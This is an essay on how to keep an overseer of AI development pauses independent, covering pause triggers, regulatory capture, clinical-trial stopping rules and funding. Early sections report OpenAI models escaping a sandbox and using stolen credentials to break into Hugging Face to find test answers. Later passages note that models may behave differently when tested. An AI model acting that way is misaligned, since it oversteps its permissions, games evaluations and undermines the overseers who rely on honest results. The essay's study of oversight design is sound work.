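# How to keep an independent overseer of AI development pauses independent

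## What the overseer would judge, and what independence means

An independent overseer of AI development pauses is a body that judges whether it is time for AI companies to stop or slow their work. It might only advise, or it might have the power to decide. It would watch frontier developers (also called labs), the companies that train the most capable AI models. It would judge pause triggers, which are conditions that companies or governments agree in advance and that call for development to stop or slow when they are met. A trigger might be a test result, such as a model breaking into a well-defended network without human help, or an event in the world.

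Lawmakers need a more precise criterion than "most capable". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed one in a framework for the US Congress in June 2026. Its rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026).

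Some developers already have their own triggers for a pause, but a case from July 2026 shows the problem with letting them judge whether those triggers have been met. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside safety experts believed the episode may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own policies, at which OpenAI has promised to halt development and resume only with stronger safeguards. When Nolan wrote, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the episode had crossed that threshold. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the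 unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it.

OpenAI may have judged the matter scrupulously, but outsiders had little reason to rely on its answer because it had set the threshold, held much of the evidence and would have been worse off if it had answered yes. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), so a three-month pause could erase the leader's advantage.

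### The calls to slow down in 2026

Calls to pause AI go back at least to 2023. In 2026 they began to come from inside the companies. On 28 July employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 names that day, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. Willison (2026) put the figure at 1,324 by early August. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability without stopping them. They did not ask anyone to start pacing, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan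 that the companies want the option of slowing later, with a third party's support.

Some critics called the letter an attempt by the industry to shape its own regulation, or asked why companies wanted Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in both complaints. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter far too soft and asked how oversight would solve the problem at all, in a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Soares has a point, because an overseer can establish that a model is dangerous without knowing how to make it safe. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argued that the US government could already require pacing, even at short notice, though preparation would make it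 work better.

Amodei soon went further than the letter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, argued that developers must slow down now. He gave two reasons. Since about the summer AI had been speeding up the construction of the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. And the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that a more capable group of models, equally misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. His plan had three steps:

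- outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer;
- developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei's idea of pacing includes an outside judge. Training continues, but developers get time to make their models safe, and third-party evaluators confirm that they have done so.

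*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block internal training as well as releases. The law would require embedded evaluators. A "speed limit" would impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a significantly more capable model could help improve its successors. The fifth principle, pacing, is in effect a pause trigger, because it would bar the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

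Amodei also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). His own company illustrates why, since it adopted a waiting period of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommends for the law. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) links the gap to investor pressure to roll out models. Amodei presents the 14-day period as an experiment and says that Anthropic may lengthen it.

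Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Anthropic is therefore the judge of whether its own condition for stopping has been met, as OpenAI was in July.

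Those who want a pause think Amodei has misjudged the time needed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and would resume only if negotiations failed. His group estimates from its models that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to ease off the accelerator when the only safe course is to stop the car. Irving (2026), in *Against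 strawmanning unilateral pauses*, makes the more limited proposal that one company pause its capability work on its own terms and resume if the others do not follow.

Both camps need an overseer, either to judge whether safeguards have kept up with capabilities under pacing or to decide when a pause may end. Lifland would end a pause only with high confidence that developers know how to build such systems safely, which is hard to measure directly. He doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls given the current state of risk assessment. It matters more whose interests the overseer has in mind when the evidence leaves more room for judgement.

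### How capture happens

Capture is the steady shift of an overseer's judgement towards the interests of those it oversees, or of another party with a stake. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, explains that his argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which firms lack but would like to use, above all to keep competitors out. Firms with a lot at stake in a rule will fund campaigns and find jobs for party members, while voters with little at stake have no reason to read it. Officials therefore come to favour the industry, and Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry".

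Stigler's "as a rule" was too strong. He tested the theory on only two kinds of state regulation, truck weights and occupational licences. He found that states set stricter limits on trucks where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed most with trains, and he attributed this to the railways' influence. But population may also explain the pattern, since thinly populated states would have longer hauls anyway and fewer people on the road whom heavy trucks could endanger. Within a few years, the United States also deregulated airlines and trucking, while consumer and environmental rules multiplied against industry's wishes. Stigler's advice about incentives survives these objections. He thought that preaching to commissioners was useless, and that the remedy was to change their political support and reward them on some basis other than their services to the industry.

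In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss complain that observers diagnose capture far too readily, relying on plausible stories instead of proof. Their definition, which The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, requires that regulation turn consistently or repeatedly from the public interest towards the industry's, through "the intent and action of the industry itself". They also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, regulation serves the public less well than it could but still does some good on balance. For example, a weakly captured AI overseer might declare a few weeks late that a trigger for a pause had been met. Under strong capture, regulation does net harm, as it might if the overseer certified dangerous models as safe and so persuaded legislators that they needn't act.

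*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014), a study of American bank regulators before 2008, is the best guide to how firms influence their regulators. The most obvious way is through money. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the savings institutions it regulated, seems to have tried to attract them by promising lax rules, and it let one of them, IndyMac, backdate an injection of capital to look sounder than it was. Firms can also support legislators, who then put pressure on the agency.

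Career prospects can influence individual officials. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several industry-friendly decisions and left just over a year later to become a vice-president at a regulated company. They call capture only plausible in this case, because the sequence of events doesn't show what the commissioner was thinking. An AI evaluator whose most likely next employer is a frontier developer would raise the same suspicion, whether or not it was deserved.

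An overseer may also depend on the developer for information. Kwak cites the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley's observation that an agency acting in good faith can still lack the means to review a firm's information sceptically. The dependence is greater in AI because overseers also lack agreed ways to measure some risks. Commenting on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that recursive self-improvement and loss of control have no agreed methods of evaluation, and that the framework would have CAISI, a government body, develop them later with the firms being evaluated. A developer that helps design an evaluation has some influence over the result.

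A shared outlook is the hardest threat to independence to guard against, because it can develop without anyone doing anything improper. According to a summary in ProMarket, an outlet of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Kwak argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as their own kind, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Financial regulators came to believe sincerely that deregulation served the public. A small field in which evaluators and developers have trained together and read the same papers seems at least as vulnerable to this influence.

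Kwak warns that bad outcomes do not establish bad policy, because policies only shift the odds. The same reasoning applies to good outcomes after a pause judgement. If an overseer says no and nothing terrible follows, the public has learned very little about whether the overseer judged well.

A close relationship with developers can also be useful, because an overseer that kept its distance would remain ignorant of their work. Reiss (2014) objects that the word "capture" condemns every close relationship between regulator and industry in advance, and so hides the benefits that a literature on collaboration draws on.

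### Pressure from governments, rivals and campaigners

Carpenter and Moss's definition covers only influence by the regulated industry, but others would also try to influence an AI overseer, and governments are the most powerful of them. Nolan reports that in the two months before the July letter, the Trump administration restricted some frontier models and let others out with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials with that much discretion could use an overseer to punish a company they disliked. Officials anxious about China could as easily press it to find that no trigger had been met. Amodei proposes that blocking decisions follow a defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which addresses the risk of punishment better than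 the risk of pressure not to act.

Rival firms have mixed motives. Costly safety rules burden small companies more than large ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) illustrates this with drug approval and with the Dodd-Frank banking reforms, after which many smaller banks left the market. This is why some people suspect that leading developers call for regulation to protect their lead, and Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of this. The size thresholds in Anthropic's framework reduce the worry by exempting small firms, but they don't address the incentive of a second-place developer, which would gain a lot if an overseer paused only the leader.

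Some people want a pause for unselfish reasons. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, holds that the downsides of too much regulation are minuscule compared with the importance of stopping dangerous AI soon. Even if she is right, an overseer whose members or funders all shared her view would be tempted to declare a trigger met on thin evidence, and developers would have good grounds to dismiss its findings. The overseer's job is to judge whether the agreed condition has been met, which is a separate question from whether a pause would be good.

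### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is what an overseer's statute, charter or contracts provide. Actual independence is the degree to which its judgements are free of outside influence in practice. The two can differ greatly. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, under which a federal commission supervised the railways. In a letter that Carpenter and Moss reprint, Olney wrote that the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", yet it satisfied the popular demand for control and shielded the railways from harsher laws. He expected that the older the commission grew, the more it would see things as the railways did. Carpenter and Moss rightly note that the letter proves only what one interested observer predicted, but it clearly describes what a company might want from an overseer.

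Independence is also easy to confuse with expertise and power. A panel of retired judges might be beyond anyone's influence but unable to follow an argument about a model's test results. An overseer that can only advise may judge with complete freedom and still change nothing. Nor does power ensure independence, since an overseer with the authority to halt training may never use it. Before 2008, Kwak recounts, the big investment banks gave the Securities and Exchange Commission new powers of oversight in exchange for looser capital rules, and the agency left those powers essentially unused.

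Accountability conflicts with independence more directly, but an overseer that answers to nobody is free to be arbitrary. The two are compatible if the overseer has to justify its decisions and show that it kept to its remit, and nobody can punish it for an unwelcome conclusion. Holding it to account this way requires a standard to judge it against. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket inferring the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed, and looking for capture where policy serves the industry instead of the statute's purpose. A clearly written pause trigger would provide the same kind of standard for an AI overseer.

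Designers of such a body therefore have to settle its remit first: what the trigger is, how much evidence is enough to declare it met, and whether the overseer can stop development or only advise. They then have to decide who pays for it, who appoints its members, who, if anyone, can remove them, and which ties to developers, governments or campaigns disqualify a person from judging. The overseer also needs to see what goes on inside a developer and to be able to publish its findings even if the developer objects. Outsiders need a way to check whether the overseer is still independent, and the same checks apply to the arrangements that companies and governments had set up or proposed by late 2026.

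## Setting the trigger, the decision rule and the power to pause

Almost everyone agrees that developers should pause if their models become dangerous enough, but that agreement breaks down when someone has to say how dangerous is enough. *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett's 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that labs should pause on detecting "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The proposal leaves the threshold open. It should be high because a pause is so intrusive, but it is worthless if dangerous models can fall below it. Whoever interprets "sufficiently" decides whether a company loses months of work, so everyone with a stake has a reason to pressure that person.

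Anthropic faced this difficulty in February 2026, when it had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. A yes would have triggered stricter requirements under its own policy. Most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model. According to the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought better tooling could make the model a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months. They may well have been right, but all 16 worked for the company that wanted to release the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the release but concluded that the process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for a later, stronger model.

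OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber capability has caused similar trouble. In August 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the threshold. To its credit, OpenAI wrote that this had added urgency to its work on safeguards. But a pause trigger requires a definite answer, and unless someone has to decide by a set date whether a model meets the threshold, a developer can leave the question open indefinitely.

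### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Vague triggers are also easier to abandon. Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-executive director Sarah Myers West says the policy meant that if Anthropic believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

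The third version of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed that unilateral commitment. In it, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular risk reports and public safety goals. Anthropic would still delay development if it thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, but Anthropic itself judges whether both conditions are met.

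The company gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments had not followed with rules of their own. Some safeguards that the old policy required at higher levels, such as security against the most capable states, were more than any single company could provide. And if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

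Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. Painter also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that alarmed anyone.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, and it applies to any promise that a company makes alone. It also means that such a promise binds only until keeping it hurts the company, which is when the public needs it. An overseer's trigger therefore has to be set in a law or contract that the developer cannot amend by itself. Companies can also use their discretion to be cautious. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that in late November Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about self-improvement. No outsider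 could have required or extended that delay.

### What could serve as a trigger

Capability tests come closest to measuring what people fear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, such as the ability to help someone with basic training build a biological weapon. Testers can then ask novices to work through a simulated version of the task, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model helps.

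The developer holds the model and usually many of the tests, so it has several ways to keep a score down. It can give the model poor tools, stop the test early or train the model to do badly on that kind of question. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, without anyone at the company intending it. And once models score near the maximum, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.6, a test can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one.

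Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is easier for outsiders to check, because chip owners and cloud companies have records too. Unfortunately, it is a poor guide to danger. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining could miss gains from other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Better algorithms have since further weakened the link between compute and danger. According to figures that Faisal reports, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer could also stay under such a threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, or by splitting the work into runs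 that it counts separately.

If the main worry is AI that builds better AI, an overseer could directly measure the share of research that AI does or how much it speeds researchers up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives examples of such data. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Claude was also the judge for a measure of success on open-ended tasks, which reached 76% in May.

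The developer holds nearly all of this evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research relied substantially on non-public material such as internal tests and monitoring. In October 2026, METR itself checked the company's speed-up figure. At present a company has some reason to advertise a large speed-up, because it impresses investors and recruits. If a large figure could halt its work, the company would have a strong reason to report a small one, and could easily do so if the figure came from surveys and line counts.

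Incidents are the hardest trigger to dispute. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, nobody had to debate whether a test score predicted real behaviour. But an incident trigger goes off only after some harm has been done, and the developer often learns of the incident first and holds the logs. The developer can classify a break-in as a minor fault, or find fewer incidents by monitoring its models less closely. An incident trigger therefore needs a duty to report and a definition that leaves someone other than the developer to grade the severity. It works best as a backup to a trigger that can go off earlier.

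### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a candidate that looks much more precise, based on pretraining loss. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how well it predicts text at the end of this stage. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and the training process rewards success.

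To calculate the loss, researchers take text that the model has not seen, record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that came next, and average −ln *p* over all of them. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

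In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own figures and argued that developers should adopt perplexity as a common measure. He proposed that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects transformative new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, is at about 0.90. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a model at 0.90 gives the right token a typical probability of about 41%, and a model at 0.68 to 0.70 gives it about 50%.

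The data also suggest that a limit could become relevant soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take about nine years at the earlier rate and about fifteen months at the later one. OpenAI measured all this on a small set of its own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it.

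Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most important weakness of a limit on loss is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three, at about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Mowshowitz notes that in OpenAI's data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differ little in loss, although almost three years separate them.

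Kaplan also thinks that developers could game the measure very easily. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises Kaplan as saying that changes to the training method could make the number worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model built never to use the letter Z. Such a model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, one Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would catch that trick at once, but subtler ones, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens or a different training objective, might have innocent explanations.

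Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights Anthropic's related concern that developers could find better ways to train while the limit holds.

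In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models with downloadable weights and the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier as a whole (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held at the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The true effect might be smaller, because developers under a limit would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning than the developers of these models did.

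Comparing companies is also awkward. Davidmanheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token, so a limit that ignored this difference would bind Anthropic before OpenAI. OpenAI staff answered that they had made no specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are probably right, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared test set without much trouble. But even a technical convention such as how to count tokens can favour one company, so no company should choose it.

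Kaplan would track loss alongside a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working in the companies would verify the numbers. This set of measures covers more of the danger but loses some of the precision that made OpenAI's idea attractive, and an index that Anthropic computes internally is no more neutral than a loss that OpenAI measures on its own code. Larsen and colleagues favour the loss limit more than Kaplan does. They would support even its simple form, as a standard to improve later, provided a reasonable third party adjudicated. They note that Pachocki's post doesn't say who that would be.

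### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have long had to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether to stop something valuable. In a large clinical trial, a data monitoring committee examines the results while the trial is running. It recommends stopping if the treatment is doing harm, or works so well that doctors should no longer withhold it from the comparison group. Most members are doctors who know the disease, at least one is a statistician, and some committees include an ethicist. The sponsor, usually a drug company or a public research institute, appoints and pays the members.

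The sponsor's funding is an obvious weakness, but the sponsor's staff do not see how patients are faring in each treatment group. A statistician from outside the team that runs the trial prepares the unblinded comparison, and the committee discusses it in a closed session. A sponsor that does not know how its trial is going will find it hard to lobby for a convenient answer. An AI developer, by contrast, sees every result first and decides what the overseer sees. An AI overseer could copy part of the medical arrangement by running certain tests itself and keeping the scores from the developer until it has ruled.

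The trial's protocol also limits the committee's discretion by fixing a stopping rule before the first result comes in. The usual statistic is *z*, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error. If the treatment did nothing and the committee looked at the data only once, *z* would be beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time. But if the committee looked five times and used 1.96 each time, the chance of a false alarm would rise to about 14%.

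Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution in 1979. With *K* equally spaced looks, the committee stops at look *k* only if *z* exceeds *C* × √(*K*/*k*), where the constant *C* keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at the chosen level. For five looks and a two-sided level of 5%, *C* is about 2.04. At the first look the threshold is therefore 2.04 × √5, or 4.56, and it falls from there:

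| Look | Share of the data | *z* needed to stop | Equivalent two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

A trial with a *z* of 2.5 would continue at the second look but stop at the fourth. Early results have to be overwhelming to stop the trial because they rest on few patients and often weaken as more data come in. The last threshold is only slightly above 1.96, so the trial loses little statistical power by allowing for the earlier looks.

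Committees treat these boundaries as strong guidance and also consider side effects and outside evidence. The Women's Health Initiative trial of combined hormone therapy enrolled 16,608 American women. Its monitoring plan used O'Brien-Fleming boundaries but required less evidence to stop for harm (a one-sided significance level of 5%) than for benefit (2.5%). In May 2002 the committee recommended stopping the trial, after an average follow-up of 5.2 years out of a planned 8.5. The statistic for breast cancer had crossed its boundary, and an index that combined several diseases also pointed to net harm.

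AI triggers have no statistic this clean. The formula works because a trial randomly assigns patients to two groups, follows them separately and counts an outcome that everyone agrees matters, so statisticians know how *z* would behave if the treatment did nothing. An overseer of AI usually has one model and no comparison group. Running a test ten thousand times will measure the model's score very precisely, but it won't show whether the test measures danger. Evidence also doesn't build up towards a single answer over successive looks, because the developer has a different model by the next look. Models may also behave better when they detect a test, a problem that doesn't arise when a trial counts heart attacks.

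The shape of the boundary may also be wrong for AI. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary makes it hardest to stop early, which is sensible if a few more months of a trial put a limited number of patients at risk. If a few more months of training could produce a model that nobody can control, the overseer should be more willing to act on weak evidence and accept more false alarms.

An overseer could set a proper statistical boundary for experiments that compare novices with and without a model's help, because these have a control group. For the other triggers, the parties could still agree beforehand on the measure, the dates when results are checked, the threshold and who does the calculation, so that nobody could shift the threshold after seeing the score. They would also require less evidence to pause than to resume.

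### Advice, binding power and the default

A data monitoring committee can only make recommendations, but sponsors rarely ignore them because they would have to explain themselves to regulators, ethics boards and the doctors treating the patients. At first, AI developers who ignored a purely advisory overseer would not have to explain themselves to similar bodies. Alaga and Schuett describe four arrangements of increasing strength: developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, they sign an agreement to pause together, they all submit to a single auditor, or the law requires them to test and pause. Agreements between competitors to stop work may break antitrust law, which is a reason to require pauses by law instead.

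The companies disagree about how far the law should go. OpenAI has called for mandatory federal tests of the most capable models before release but does not want regulators to decide whether a company may deploy them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Amodei's principles would let the government block both releases and internal training. OpenAI's version helps independence because there is less reason to pressure an overseer that cannot stop anyone. But it does not solve the original problem, because the company that would lose most from a pause still makes the final decision.

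Binding power is not enough by itself, because an overseer may not use it. This happened with the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001 inspectors at another American plant found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, reactor coolant could escape. In August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order any American reactor to shut down, asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which operated Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop in the spring of 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year but never issued it. Instead, they accepted a compromise that let the plant run until 16 February.

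In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure coolant.

The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the operator. The report also found that the agency had informally set itself an unreasonably high burden of proof. Staff had looked for absolute proof that the plant was unsafe, although the rules allowed the agency to act when it lacked reasonable assurance that a plant was safe.

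The NRC rejected the criticism. Its chairman, Richard Meserve, maintained that safety had guided the staff's decision and that they had good technical grounds for thinking the plant could run safely for a few more weeks. The staff had been assessing cracked nozzles and did not know about the hole, so its discovery doesn't prove that they reasoned badly from what they knew. A stronger criticism is that the agency didn't put its full reasons in writing until December 2002, a year after the decision. By then nobody could tell how much the operator's costs had influenced the staff.

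"Reasonable assurance" is the kind of vague trigger that gives way under pressure, and at Davis-Besse the default weakened it further. The plant would keep running unless someone signed an order to shut it down, so any doubt favoured the operator. After the discovery, the default was reversed. FirstEnergy could not restart the reactor without the NRC's approval, and a special panel worked through a list of problems the company had to fix first. The reactor stayed shut until March 2004, and the episode cost FirstEnergy roughly $600 million. The NRC had the same legal powers in both periods, but the burden of proof had moved from the regulator to the company.

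By default, AI developers can continue their work unless someone stops them. A default of pausing would require an overseer's consent before each training run above a certain size, much as a drug company needs approval before it can sell a drug. That would protect the public better against an overseer that is timid, slow or captured, because its inaction would stop the work. But it would also delay work when the overseer was merely short of staff, and it would let officials punish a company by doing nothing. A middle course seems best. Development would continue until a measurable tripwire goes off, pause automatically for a short period, and resume only if the overseer allows it. The pause would then begin even if the overseer was too timid to order one.

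### Appeals, time limits and restarting

A developer that loses months of work to a pause will challenge the decision, and it should be able to. But the pause has to stay in force during the appeal, or every developer will appeal in order to keep training. Nuclear law offers a model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make an order take effect immediately when safety requires it, and the operator can then ask for a hearing and argue that the evidence was inadequate. The body that hears an AI appeal should check whether the overseer applied the agreed rule to the evidence it had. If that body could judge the danger afresh, it could replace the overseer's judgment with its own, and the developer would have a second group of people to persuade.

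If a pause lapses after 90 days whatever happens, the developer gains by answering questions slowly. If there is no deadline, the overseer has little reason to hurry, and a pause meant as a precaution can become a punishment. The overseer could instead have a fixed time to rule on each request to restart, counted from the day the developer hands over everything the overseer asked for. The pause would continue until the ruling.

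The scope of a pause affects what happens when it ends. Alaga and Schuett would stop training and deployment of the model that failed and of similar models, restrict access to similar models already in use, and halt publication of related research. They are less certain about halting the research itself. Larsen and colleagues warn that if research continues, the developer accumulates unused algorithmic improvements, which thieves could steal and which could cause a sudden jump in capability once the pause ends. Pachocki's idea of successive limits would help, since each restart would allow progress only as far as the next limit.

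The original agreement should set the conditions for restarting alongside the trigger, because a developer with idle chips will make its most persuasive case for restarting during the pause. *Coordinated pausing* asks that the developer analyse the dangerous capability, put safeguards in place and meet safety thresholds before it resumes. Pachocki's condition, a new way of monitoring what models are doing, is more concrete. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If that is correct, the agreement should state that a pause might last for years, so that developers know this before they sign.

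## Paying for the overseer

An overseer with the power to keep a model paused needs to hire people who could otherwise work for the developer, and to pay them close to what the developer would. METR has written that fundraising limits its recruiting, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". The overseer also needs computing power, secure offices and lawyers every year, including any year in which it tells the industry's largest company to stop development.

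The overseer's money can come from a fee on the developer under review, a compulsory levy on every firm in the industry, a government appropriation, philanthropy or an endowed trust. Each source gives somebody influence, and how much depends on whether the payer can choose the overseer, change the amount, or stop paying after an unwelcome finding.

### When the firm under review pays

The strongest evidence comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. Auditors and plants both told researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements. Reports were for sale even though audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years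 in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

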